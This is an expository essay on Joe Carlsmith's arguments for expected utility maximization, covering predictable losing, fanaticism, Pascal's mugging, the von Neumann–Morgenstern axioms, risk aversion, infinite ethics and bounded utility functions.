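# Joe Carlsmith on expected utility, small probabilities and AI risk

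## Expected utility and the worry about tiny probabilities

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who writes about how to choose under uncertainty and about whether advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe for humanity. The two subjects are connected because someone who wants to do good can often choose between a certain, modest benefit and a small chance of an enormous one, such as a career spent trying to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. Carlsmith defends expected utility maximization, a standard rule for such choices, which often favors the small chance. He also thinks the rule leads to conclusions that are very hard to accept, and he has not found a way to keep the rule without them.

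Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and helped write Claude's constitution, as he told an audience at Yale Law School (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). Before that he spent nearly seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which he joined at the start of 2019 to study how much powerful AI should matter to its priorities. He describes his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

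Carlsmith wrote all the relevant texts while at Open Philanthropy. In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), he put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. His essay *On infinite ethics* (January 2022) deals with what happens to moral reasoning when the number of people affected has no limit. The four essays of *On expected utility* (March 2022) contain most of his case for maximizing expected utility. That autumn he submitted his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, made from three of his essays, including *On infinite ethics*.

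### The rule and a picture of it

To apply the rule, a person gives each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome would be. The expected utility of the action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, then

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

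Expected utility maximization means choosing the action for which this sum is highest, or choosing as if one did.

Carlsmith's opening example has two options. Option A saves one life for certain. Option B has a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives and otherwise saves nobody. Count each life saved as one unit of utility:

EU(A) = 1 × 1 = 1

EU(B) = (0.01 × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 10

So B comes out ten times better, and the chance would have to fall to 0.1% before the two options tied. Part of this result comes from ethics rather than the rule. It depends on counting a thousand lives as a thousand times better than one, and someone who thought them less than a hundred times better could follow the same rule and choose A. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian also say that the rule is neutral about what has value in *Expected Utility Maximization*, a 2024 adaptation of the first two essays.

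The words "as if" mean only that an ideally rational person's choices would fit some set of probabilities and utilities, not that anyone sensible works out such a sum before every decision. Some preferences can't fit the rule. If you prefer puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies, the utility of puppies would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. Carlsmith says it is a hard question what preferences a thing has, if it has any, and even a rock could be maximizing a utility function that values sitting still. But once the preferences are settled, he argues, it is far from trivial that they fit the rule.

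Carlsmith pictures expected utility as a city built on a one-by-one square. Each possible outcome gets a plot whose area equals its probability, with a building as high as the outcome's utility. The volume of each building is then probability times utility, and the volume of the whole city is the action's expected utility. Option A is a one-storey building that covers the entire square. Option B is a thousand-storey tower that covers a hundredth of the square, in one corner, and leaves the rest empty. The tower has ten times the volume of the low building. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian suggest that people who prefer A are misjudging the tower's height, because nobody can properly imagine a thousand separate lives.

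That may well explain some of the resistance to B. But the picture only restates the arithmetic, and it gives no reason to think that volume is what matters. Someone who objected to the 99% chance of saving nobody will also object to the empty ground that represents it in the city.

### Why the long run is not enough

The objection to B is that whoever chooses it will probably watch a thousand people die, having given up the chance to save one of them. Carlsmith uses "predictably losing" to mean choosing an option that will probably leave you with the worse result, and he wanted to know why anyone should do it.

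The usual answer appeals to repetition. Suppose you face the choice 10,000 times, and the outcomes are independent. Choosing A every time saves 10,000 people, while choosing B every time succeeds about 100 times and saves about 100,000. The chance that B does worse than A is negligible. Over enough repetitions, the option with ten times the expected utility saves very close to ten times as many lives.

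Carlsmith calls this the "quick argument" and thinks it fails for more than one reason. The most basic is that some choices come only once. If choosing between A and B were the only thing you ever did, defenders of the rule would still want you to choose B, but an argument about what happens over thousands of choices would not apply to you.

Real life is closer to the single choice than to the 10,000. At a 1% chance each time, it takes 69 independent attempts before even one success is more likely than not, and people can change careers a few times at most. They also get poor feedback on whether their work is making any difference, so they may not know when to change. Carlsmith raises the example because he thinks it can be worth spending a whole career on preventing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), even if the risk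 is low and the work will probably turn out to be irrelevant. He would have no good reason to think this if the long-run argument were the only support for the rule.

Repeating a gamble many times can also fail to average out the risk, because the failures may be correlated. Carlsmith's example replaces the dice with digits of pi. Suppose that B saves the thousand people only if seven particular digits, far along in the expansion, are all odd. For someone who has not looked them up, the chance is about 0.8%, roughly the 1% of the original case. But the digits are the same on every attempt, so if one of them is even, a person could choose B every day for a lifetime without saving anybody, and would never find out if the results stayed hidden. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian give a more everyday version, in which a charity can give an old medicine to a thousand patients with a new strain of a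 disease. There is a 1% chance that the medicine works for everyone with the strain and a 99% chance that it works for no one, so buying more of it does not average out the risk.

A defender might reply that the repetition can happen across people. You have one career, but thousands of others share your values, and if all of them take long shots, some will succeed. Carlsmith gives several answers. Defenders of the rule think that B is right even if nobody else ever faces such a choice, so the reply does not support their view. Some people also have goals that nobody shares, such as Carlsmith's example of Bob, who wants to eat as many corn fritters as possible and cannot expect others to join him. There is also an old problem with doing what would be good if everyone did it when you know that the others won't. Finally, failures can be correlated across people just as they can across time.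 If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and everyone who follows the rule works on deflecting it, there is still a 95% chance that all those thousands of careers achieve nothing.

This last answer seems the most damaging, because many attempts to prevent a catastrophe are like the asteroid case. They depend on whether the danger is real, and adding people does not turn that one uncertain fact into many independent ones.

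Carlsmith therefore looks for other support in theorems that connect the rule to conditions that rational choices plausibly meet, and in arguments about the people whose lives are at stake in B. He did not want to take the theorems on trust, because following the rule meant predictably letting people die, and he wanted to feel the reason for it in his "gut".

### Fanaticism, the wager and the mugging

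If the rule is right about B, it is hard to reject it in more extreme cases. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on the same website as the 2024 adaptation, starts from the same choice and repeatedly lowers the chance of success while raising the number of lives.

| Option | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
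| C | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Z | 10⁻²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10 |

Options B, C and Z have the same expected utility, so anyone who chooses B over A because of its expected utility must also choose Z over A. Choosing Z means letting one person die in exchange for a benefit that will almost certainly never happen.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the general view that any certain good, however great, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently greater one. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson define it formally as the claim that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. Expected utility maximization implies this whenever utilities have no upper limit. If x has utility u, any y with a utility greater than u/p is enough, and without a limit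 such a y always exists. A bounded utility function, which has a ceiling and a floor, blocks this step. Because fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small, a person can choose B at 1% and refuse Z without being a fanatic, but they need to explain the difference by something other than the size of the sum.

The problem is much older than the word. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to wager on God, whether by believing or by living as a believer would. In the version that Hájek and Jackson set out, salvation has infinite utility and every other outcome has some finite utility. Let p be the probability that God exists, and f the utility of wagering on a God who does not exist. The expected utility of wagering is then

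(p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f) = ∞

as long as p is above zero, while the expected utility of declining is finite. It makes no difference whether p is a half or one in a trillion. This is Pascal's wager, and the infinite payoff gives it an odd weakness. Suppose you buy a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and resolve to wager on God only if you win. Your expected utility is already infinite, so the sum gives you no reason to prefer wagering outright.

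Hájek and Jackson also describe a repair that doesn't need an infinite reward. The wager has a finite audience, so some member gives God's existence the smallest positive probability. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade everyone else too.

Pascal's mugging applies this finite version to a crime. Hájek and Jackson trace the story and its name to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and take their figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version. A stranger stops Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet. The stranger has no weapon but promises to use magic to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the promise is true at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

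### Probable failure, invented numbers and adversaries

Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but the case has several suspicious features that need to be considered separately. Someone who rejects the mugging may have no objection to option B.

In the choice between A and B, the only thing to dislike is the high chance of failure, since the example fixes the chance of success at 1% and nobody is trying to cheat. The same is true of Z, except that failure is much closer to certain. So if Z is unreasonable, it must be because the probability of success is so small.

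Pascal also made up the probability he uses with the mugger. He has no evidence for one in 10 quadrillion in particular, but his decision depends on it. Had he picked a figure a thousand times smaller, the expected gain would have been a tenth of a day and he would have kept his wallet. Hájek and Jackson point out that people often can't give a precise probability even for ordinary matters, such as whether a neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. The same worry can apply to the 1% case. A reader who commented on *On expected utility, part 2*, the essay in which Carlsmith defends predictably losing, said that in a real emergency one should ask how sure anyone can be that the chance is 1%, whereas near-certainty of saving one person must rest on some clear reason. Option B looked much more clearly right to the same reader in an imagined slower case where the 1% was known, which suggests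 that, at least for this reader, much of the trouble had come from doubting the number.

Unlike an asteroid, the mugger is an adversary who can respond to what Pascal believes. He chooses the size of the promised reward and can freely increase it if Pascal hesitates. A person known to pay in response to such promises will also attract more of them, which is an ordinary reason to refuse.

Hájek and Jackson show that the problem can arise without an adversary, so keeping the rule and being wary of strangers who make large promises doesn't solve it. There is some tiny probability that a random person in a stadium crowd, who has never spoken to you, would reward a gift of your wallet with an enormous number of happy days, and the calculation can favour walking over and offering it. There is also some tiny probability that the person would repay you with an enormous number of days of misery. Once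 both possibilities are included, the invented numbers make it hard to tell which choice the rule favours, even with no mugger involved.

A bet with a very small probability of success does not always look foolish. Hájek and Jackson repeat a case of Kaczmarek's in which a warlord holds a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance is minute, yet handing over the wallet seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. A wallet is a small price, and people know how to forecast snow. This case counts against the simplest remedy, treating every probability below some cut-off as zero, because a cut-off low enough to allow the warlord's offer might also allow the mugger's.

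Some probabilities are Pascalian, meaning that it seems unreasonable to let them drive a choice, however large the payoff. Carlsmith is fairly confident that 1% is not Pascalian, but he says he does not know how to tell which probabilities are. Almost nobody would act on a probability of 10⁻²⁶, but it is unclear where between the two, if anywhere, a probability becomes too small to act on. His best guess at an answer involves bounded utility functions, though he has not worked it out and does not expect to like the result.

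## One life for certain, or a 1% chance of a thousand

The appeal to the long run fails for a choice that comes only once, so Carlsmith needs another reason to prefer a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives (option B) to saving one life for certain (option A). His basic answer is that a thousand lives matter enough to be worth the likely failure. He doesn't think this makes the failure any less of a loss. Someone who takes a long shot should keep trying to improve the odds, and if they lose, they can't excuse the result by saying it was always a long shot. *On expected utility, part 2* contains three arguments meant to make the case for B easier to feel, each starting from a choice most people find easy.

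### Seven coin flips

Carlsmith would rather flip a coin and save five people if it lands heads than save one for certain, and at even odds he doesn't worry about predictably losing. He would also choose a coin flip that saves fifteen over saving five for certain. Combining the two flips gives a bet that saves fifteen people if both coins land heads and nobody otherwise. This bet fails three times in four, and some people who accepted both single flips will hesitate. But it is equivalent to making the two earlier choices in sequence: you give up saving one person for the first flip, and if it lands heads, you give up saving five for a second flip that could save fifteen.

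Someone who accepts each flip but refuses the pair has different preferences before and after the first coin lands. Carlsmith shows how this could cost them money. If they start with a ticket for the two-coin gamble, they will pay a dollar to exchange it for a ticket that saves five people on a single head. If the coin then lands heads, as it does half the time, they will pay another dollar to go back to the second flip. They have then spent two dollars to end up where the original ticket would have left them.

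To get from here to option B, Carlsmith supposes that you are always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and flipping a coin to save twice as many. Saving one life for certain is then as good as saving two if you win one flip, or four if you win two. With seven flips, the chance of winning them all is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, and the number of lives saved is 2⁷, or 128. Option B has a higher chance of success (1%) and saves more people (1,000), so it must be better than saving one life for certain.

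The number of lives a person requires for each one they risk doesn't have to be exactly two, as Carlsmith notes, but it does have to be fairly low for the argument to work. Someone who requires two and a half would need about 610 lives after seven flips, so B is still good enough. Someone who always requires three would need 2,187, and the argument gives them no reason to choose B. The cut-off is about 2.7. Most people would probably risk one stranger's life for an even chance of saving three. If utility has no ceiling, the flips can continue past seven, which Carlsmith calls a red flag.

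### Ten people on every ball

The next argument replaces the coins with an urn of 100 numbered balls. Option B saves all thousand people if you draw ball 1. It makes no difference to Bob, one of the thousand, whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since the two are equally likely. So we can move Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3, John to ball 4, and so on until each ball saves ten people. Now ten people will live whichever ball you draw, which is clearly better than saving one for certain. If none of these moves changed the gamble's value, the original option B is also better than saving one for certain.

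No move makes any difference to the person who moves, but it could matter to someone choosing for the whole group. When Bob moves to ball 2, the chance that at least one person survives rises from 1% to 2%, and by the end it is 100%. A rescuer who particularly wants to avoid saving nobody will therefore see moving Bob as a small improvement, and will not agree that B was as good as saving ten lives for certain.

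The argument assumes that the value of saving Bob doesn't depend on how many others survive along with him. Carlsmith accepts that this is plausible for lives, which makes them an easy case. He also gives a general theorem from the philosopher John Broome, who credits it to Gérard Debreu. If your ranking of what happens in any group of possible states never depends on what happens in the other states, then, given some technical conditions, a gamble's value is a sum of values for the separate states. If the states are also equally likely and it doesn't matter which outcome goes with which state, ranking gambles by that sum is the same as ranking them by expected utility.

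### What the people in the water want

Suppose a thousand people are drowning. Option A saves one of them at random, and option B has a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1% chance of living under A and a 1% chance under B, so every one of them wants you to choose B. Carlsmith finds this argument especially compelling for altruistic projects. He asks whether someone who still chooses A is trying to help people or to be a person who saved a life. A reader commented on *On expected utility, part 1* that much of what people get from saving someone is good feeling and reputation, which don't grow in proportion to the number saved. That might explain why A is attractive, but it doesn't give the drowning people a reason to accept A.

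Their agreement depends on not knowing whom A would save. If everyone knows A would save Alice, she is certain to live under A but has only a 1% chance under B, so she will object. Philosophers discuss this as the difference between identified and statistical lives. Carlsmith thinks this difference shouldn't matter. If it did, all thousand people should pay large amounts to stop you from finding out whom A would save, and plausibly you should pay too, so that you could keep doing what everyone wants. He leaves the debate there, adding that this objection has nothing to do with predictably losing.

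Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's fuller reply is that if everyone's interests count equally, giving each of the thousand people a 0.1% chance of rescue can't be morally worse than saving one arbitrary person for certain. Option B is better than those equal small chances, so it is also better than saving the person whose name you know. Their own example of two charities depends on this reply, because the one patient Charity A would cure need not be among the thousand Charity B might cure. Without it, the argument from what everyone wants wouldn't apply to that example. The reply works well against someone who merely finds a known face more moving, but someone who thinks they owe Alice a rescue, perhaps because they promised her one, won't agree that she is an arbitrary person.

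### The axioms behind the coin flips

The coin-flip argument is a small piece of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Carlsmith explains it by imagining that God offers you choices between lotteries whose prizes are entire worlds, while you stand outside all of them. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, you prefer one of them or you are indifferent.
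- Transitivity: if you prefer a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, you prefer the first to the third.
- Independence: if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if you rank three lotteries as best, middle and worst, you would give up the middle one for the best combined with a small enough chance of the worst. You would also keep the middle one rather than take the worst combined with a small enough chance of the best.

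Your choices satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value you always maximize. Carlsmith defends continuity even though it implies that you would accept some risk of death to eat at a better restaurant. He thinks you should, because the risk can be far smaller than the risk of walking a few blocks to get there.

His sketch of the proof uses four worlds, which you rank from best to worst as puppies, frogs, flowers and mud. Puppies have a utility of 1 and mud has a utility of 0. The utility of frogs is the chance of puppies in the lottery between puppies and mud that you like exactly as much as frogs. If that chance is 80%, frogs have a utility of 0.8. If you like flowers exactly as much as a 10% chance of puppies and a 90% chance of mud, flowers have a utility of 0.1.

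Now take a lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers. Independence allows you to replace each prize with the puppies-and-mud lottery that you like equally, which leaves only puppies and mud. The chance of puppies is

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31

and this is also the expected utility of the original lottery. You can turn any other lottery into a chance of puppies in the same way. Since you always want the higher chance of puppies, you always choose the higher expected utility.

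The coin-flip argument uses independence in the same way. You prefer a coin flip for fifteen lives to saving five for certain. By independence, you must keep that preference when each option is mixed with a 50% chance of saving nobody. The first mixture is the two-coin gamble and the second is a single flip for five lives, so you must prefer the two-coin gamble to the single flip. You already prefer the single flip to saving one life for certain, so by transitivity you must also prefer the two-coin gamble to saving one life for certain.

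The theorem alone does not settle the choice between A and B, because someone who values saving a thousand lives less than a hundred times as much as saving one can choose A and still satisfy every axiom. Carlsmith needs the easy choices about coins, balls and drowning people to show that few of us really value lives that way.

The theorem also takes probabilities for granted, and Carlsmith looks at three other results that might justify them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose you think 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if one candidate wins an election, and the same for a rival, but 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if either wins. A bookmaker can buy the two single tickets from you and sell you the combined one, and you lose ten cents whatever happens. Carlsmith's main worry is that this argument already treats money as a stand-in for utility.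 Cox's theorem starts from conditions on degrees of belief, for example that a claim's negation becomes less plausible as the claim becomes more plausible, and shows that such beliefs must behave like probabilities. He says the proof is still mostly a black box to him and that some statements of it apparently have errors. The complete class theorem says that any policy that can't be improved in one possible world without doing worse in another maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities that rules out no world. Carlsmith admits that this theorem assumes utilities from the start and doesn't tell you to act on the probabilities you actually have. It may also rule out very few policies, because there is a possible world in which gods reward you for stabbing a pencil into your eye.

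### The garden and the deer

Lives, coins and urns come with convenient numbers, and most choices don't. Carlsmith's example is an afternoon when you want to go for a walk but have heard at the village pub, which is not very reliable, that deer are eating people's gardens. If you stay at home you can shoo them away. Suppose the garden is worth ten walks to you. Give a walk with the garden intact a utility of 1, a walk with the garden eaten 0, and an afternoon on guard 0.9. If p is the chance that the deer come, then

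EU(walk) = 1 − p

EU(stay) = 0.9

and walking is better only if p is below 10%. You might say that nobody can estimate the chance of deer, but you still have to go or stay. If you go, you are treating the chance as less than 10%, whatever you say about it.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If you put the chance at 1% but refuse to compare gardens with walks, then by staying at home you treat the garden as worth more than a hundred walks. If you refuse to give either number, staying could mean that you put the chance at 1% and value the garden at 150 walks, or that you put it at 10% and value the garden at 15. Other choices can show which is right. For example, you might be offered a choice between winning a million dollars if the deer come and winning it if you draw one particular ball from an urn of twenty. The ball is the better bet if you put the chance of deer at 1%, and the deer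 are the better bet if you put it at 10%.

Carlsmith calls this taking responsibility. People who want their choices to fit the rule are always weighting outcomes and chances, and they can do it with more or less care. But the rule doesn't supply the weights. If your answers conflict, the rule requires you to revise them but doesn't determine which one to change. Carlsmith had hoped the theorems would show him whether money should go to reducing existential risk or to bednets against malaria, and he concluded that in the end "you just have to decide".

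### Options that can't be ranked

Some people would say they can't rank the walk and the garden at all, which violates completeness. Elliott Thornley defends the possibility of such preferences in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay on whether advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. You can still pick one when you have to, so going for a walk doesn't show that you had ranked it against the garden.

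Carlsmith replies with a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book Carlsmith recommends, uses the term for a case in which an otherwise rational person pays for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. Here you start with the egg and the dollar, swap them for the album, swap the album for the egg alone, and then pay to get the egg and the dollar back. Thornley responds by proposing a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you can swap the egg and the dollar for the album, but you won't then swap the album for the egg alone. If you know what offers are coming and your strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes you act against a preference.

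Carlsmith objected to a cruder policy, refusing to swap things you can't compare, because it misses free improvements. Under that policy, you would never trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg and the dollar. Thornley's policy allows both trades, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Carlsmith's remaining objection is that refusing to compare two options is needlessly passive. He illustrates this with a story in which God throws the lotteries you won't compare to a dog called Fido and picks the one Fido drools on more. He doesn't expect this to persuade anyone who accepts incomplete preferences, and it probably won't. The damage to his case for B is limited, though, because both options save lives, and one life and a thousand are much easier to compare than an egg and an album.

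### Caring more about the worst case

Risk aversion is a more direct threat, because it can favor A even for someone who values every life equally. The French economist Maurice Allais posed a well-known challenge to independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each pair, the options differ in only 11% of cases. In the other 89%, both options pay $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second, and independence requires you to ignore those cases.

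Carlsmith doesn't think this shows much about how people should choose, especially if the outcomes include fear or regret. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may well be worse than just winning nothing, and someone who counts the regret isn't necessarily violating independence.

That reply doesn't reach the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, since her cautious person need not feel anything in particular. On her theory, you start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. The function reflects how much you care about what happens when things go badly, and Buchak thinks that rationality allows many such functions. In one of her examples, a 0.8 chance counts as 0.64 and a 0.4 chance as 0.16, so each weight is the square of the probability. Applied to the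 two options, this gives

A: 1 × 1 = 1

B: 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1

and A is now ten times better than B. The same person wants four lives for each one they risk on a coin flip, and after seven flips they would need 16,384. They also reject the urn argument at its first step, because moving Bob makes it more likely that somebody survives.

Carlsmith has no worked-out reply. He says that he once spent some time with an earlier book of Buchak's but hasn't looked closely at the alternatives to expected utility, and that he knows of none as attractive. He adds, correctly, that any alternative must violate one of the axioms, but Buchak gives up the independence axiom on purpose.

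The drowning case gives him a better answer than the one he offers. Each person in the water will either live or die, so each prefers a 1% chance of living to a 0.1% chance, however cautious they are. A rescuer who chooses A out of caution overrules all thousand of them, including those who share the rescuer's attitude to risk. A defender of Buchak can say that the rescuer is responsible for the group's result as a whole, and that A rules out the worst one, but would still find it awkward to explain who benefits from the caution.

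Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes the wish to avoid the worst states of the world from an aversion to one's own actions doing no good. Both favor A here. Carlsmith's jibe about wanting to be someone who saved a life is fair against the second, but a person who wants to avoid the worst states may not care who saves the lives.

### When the 1% is a guess

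All of this assumes the 1% is known, and Carlsmith claims only that B is better in theory. *On expected utility, part 2* opens by warning that real cases are rarely so simple, and that people who hesitate over a calculation are sometimes responding to something it leaves out, such as how much the estimate is likely to change as they learn more.

One way to handle an uncertain estimate is to use a range. Suppose you know only that B's chance of success is between 0.05% and 2%. Its expected number of lives saved is then between 0.5 and 20. Buchak describes a rule that takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures, with more weight on the lowest if you dislike ambiguity. With three-quarters of the weight on the lowest, B is worth about 5.4 lives, compared with one for A. A comes out ahead only if the lowest figure gets more than 97% of the weight. So B can still be the better choice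 under this rule when its chance of success is quite uncertain, provided the range is roughly right. But the range is itself a guess if the true chance might be zero for reasons nobody has thought of.

Carlsmith argues against disliking ambiguity at all. Suppose you would always rather bet on an urn than on whether humans will reach Mars by 2100. You will then prefer one urn bet to a bet that they will, and another urn bet to a bet that they won't. One of the two Mars bets is certain to win, so if the two urn bets have a combined chance of winning below 100%, you have given up a certain prize for an uncertain one. This may show that you should settle on a single probability, but it can't show that the probability is any good, and Carlsmith gives no test for whether a particular 1% deserves trust. He does think people generally use expected utility too little in practice.

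## A finite utopia, or a minute chance of an infinite one

Anyone who gives up one life for a 1% chance of saving a thousand has to decide whether to accept even smaller chances of larger prizes. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines a finite world where everyone is miserable and you can press one of two buttons. The blue button is certain to turn the world into an enormous utopia that lasts trillions of years but eventually ends. The red button has a one in Graham's number chance of creating a utopia that never ends, and otherwise everyone stays miserable. Graham's number is finite, but too large to write out in full even with a digit on every atom in the observable universe.

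Call Graham's number G, the utility of the blue utopia u, and the utility of the miserable world m. If an infinite utopia has infinite utility, then

EU(blue) = u

EU(red) = (1/G × ∞) + ((1 − 1/G) × m) = ∞

and expected utility maximization favors red. Yet you could press red for trillions of years without a break and would still almost certainly never win.

Carlsmith thinks the infinite version of fanaticism is plausibly worse than the finite one. In a finite gamble, the probability and the costs still matter. If the chance of winning turns out to be a thousand times smaller than you thought, the prize has to be about a thousand times better to make up for it. With an infinite prize, red's expected utility stays infinite even if you learn that its chance of winning is smaller by another factor of Graham's number, and that pressing it also tortures a vast number of kittens for certain. The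 prize doesn't have to be a utopia either. Carlsmith replaces it with a single lizard, barely conscious and slightly happy, that floats in space for eternity. For someone who simply adds up happiness, the total is the same.

People who accept finite fanaticism sometimes say that it makes no practical difference, because real life never offers the troubling combinations of probability and payoff. Carlsmith is skeptical, though he doesn't argue the point for finite payoffs. He thinks this defense is unavailable for infinite payoffs, because any probability above zero is enough for them to outweigh any finite payoff. A probability of exactly zero seems unreasonable, since God could always appear in front of you with a set of colored buttons. An infinite fanatic therefore gives finite things no weight of their own, so that even when she kisses her children, she does it for the sake of the lizard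 or something at least as large.

The choice can also look like an ordinary decision about charity. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny probability of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favors the research.

### From seven coin flips to any probability

The problem arises with finite prizes too. If utility has no upper limit, the coin-flip argument that supports the 1% chance also leads to fanaticism. This means that for any good outcome, however great, and any probability p above zero, there is a better outcome such that a chance p of getting it is preferable to getting the first outcome for certain.

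1. Since utility has no ceiling, some better outcome is good enough that you would take a coin flip for it, with nothing on tails, over the first outcome for certain.
2. Some third outcome is good enough that you would take a coin flip for it over the second outcome for certain. By independence and transitivity, you must then prefer two winning flips for the third outcome to the first outcome for certain.
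3. Repeat this n times, until the chance of winning every flip, 0.5ⁿ, is smaller than p.
4. A chance of p is now better than the chance of winning every flip. So you must prefer a p chance of the last outcome to the first outcome for certain.

Seven flips were enough to justify taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives, but extending the same argument to 87 flips leads to fanaticism. Someone who wants two lives for each one they risk then has to give up one life for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. Someone who demands three times as many lives at each flip can refuse that offer, but has to accept the same chance of saving about 3 × 10⁴¹.

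Carlsmith says that every good argument for the rule will raise this worry if utility is unbounded. *On expected utility* explicitly leaves fanaticism unsolved, though he guesses that the answer involves a bounded utility function. His version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof assumes a bounded function, so the proof doesn't commit him to all 87 flips.

Smaller steps make it harder to say where to stop. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, you start with one year of happy life for certain, and someone offers you ten years with a probability of 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Ten trades give you ten billion years with a probability of about 99%, which sounds far better than one certain year, but after 50,000 trades your chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹.

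Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features in cases like this. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must reject transitivity, so that every trade in a series is an improvement but the last position isn't better than the first. Carlsmith's best guess, a bounded utility function, is timid.

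### A ceiling on utility

For example, suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000). Utility then always increases with n but never reaches 1.

| Certain option | Utility | Gamble | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 1 life | 0.000001 | 1% chance of saving 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| Save 1 life | 0.000001 | 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Save 1 million lives | 0.5 | 49% chance of saving any number, however large | Below 0.49 |

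Carlsmith would like the first two results, which are to take the 1% chance and refuse the absurd one. Red loses its appeal too, because even an eternal utopia would have a utility of at most 1, and Red offers only a one in Graham's number chance of it. The third result is a drawback, because someone with this function would save a million people for certain rather than take a 49% chance of saving everyone who could ever live.

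A constant larger than 1,000,000 would move this result to a larger scale, but it would also make smaller probabilities worth acting on. With the constant at a million, no chance below about one in a million is worth giving up a single life for, and at 10²⁰ that limit falls to about one in 10²⁰. Choosing the function therefore amounts to choosing where the Pascalian probabilities begin, which Carlsmith didn't know.

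A ceiling also weakens Carlsmith's argument about the drowning people. Suppose a trillion people are in the water, and you can either save a million of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving everyone. Each person's chance of living is ten thousand times better with the gamble, so they all want you to take it. The function above gives the certain rescue a utility of 0.5 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.01. Carlsmith asked what someone who refused a 1% chance of saving a thousand people was doing, if not helping people. The same question applies to someone who follows this function and refuses the gamble.

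A utility function with a ceiling can still favor long shots, as Beckstead and Thomas point out about timid theories. Suppose the function counts everyone who is alive and well anywhere, and a trillion people already are. Saving another million barely raises utility. A one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of losing the whole trillion raises it about a thousand times as much, even though it saves only a thousand lives in expectation. In this case the ceiling makes the tiny probability more attractive than it would be without one. The result also depends on how many people live in distant galaxies, which seems irrelevant to whether to rescue the million people here.

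Carlsmith answers a related worry, that no finite rescue can increase the total value of an infinite universe, by saying he would count the good an action adds and ignore the total. If utility has a ceiling, though, the utility counted this way depends on how you divide up your actions. Two separate rescues of a million people would have a combined utility of 1, while one rescue of two million would have a utility of about 0.67.

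He may have had problems like these in mind when he said he didn't expect to like the answer. They make it hard to believe both that every life counts equally and that utility has a ceiling, though they don't refute bounded utility functions.

### Ignoring small probabilities, or accepting them

A simpler proposal is to leave utility alone and treat every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, as zero. A chain of nineteen coin flips has about a one-in-524,000 chance of success, so it counts. A twentieth flip takes the chance below the cut-off, so no prize is large enough to make the whole chain worth anything. But if you had already won nineteen flips, you would risk a modest prize on the twentieth to win a much larger one. Your preference would change as the coins landed, the same inconsistency Carlsmith used to defend the two-coin gamble. The cut-off also fails when many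 people use it. If ten million people each ignore a one-in-two-million risk of killing somebody, about five people will die.

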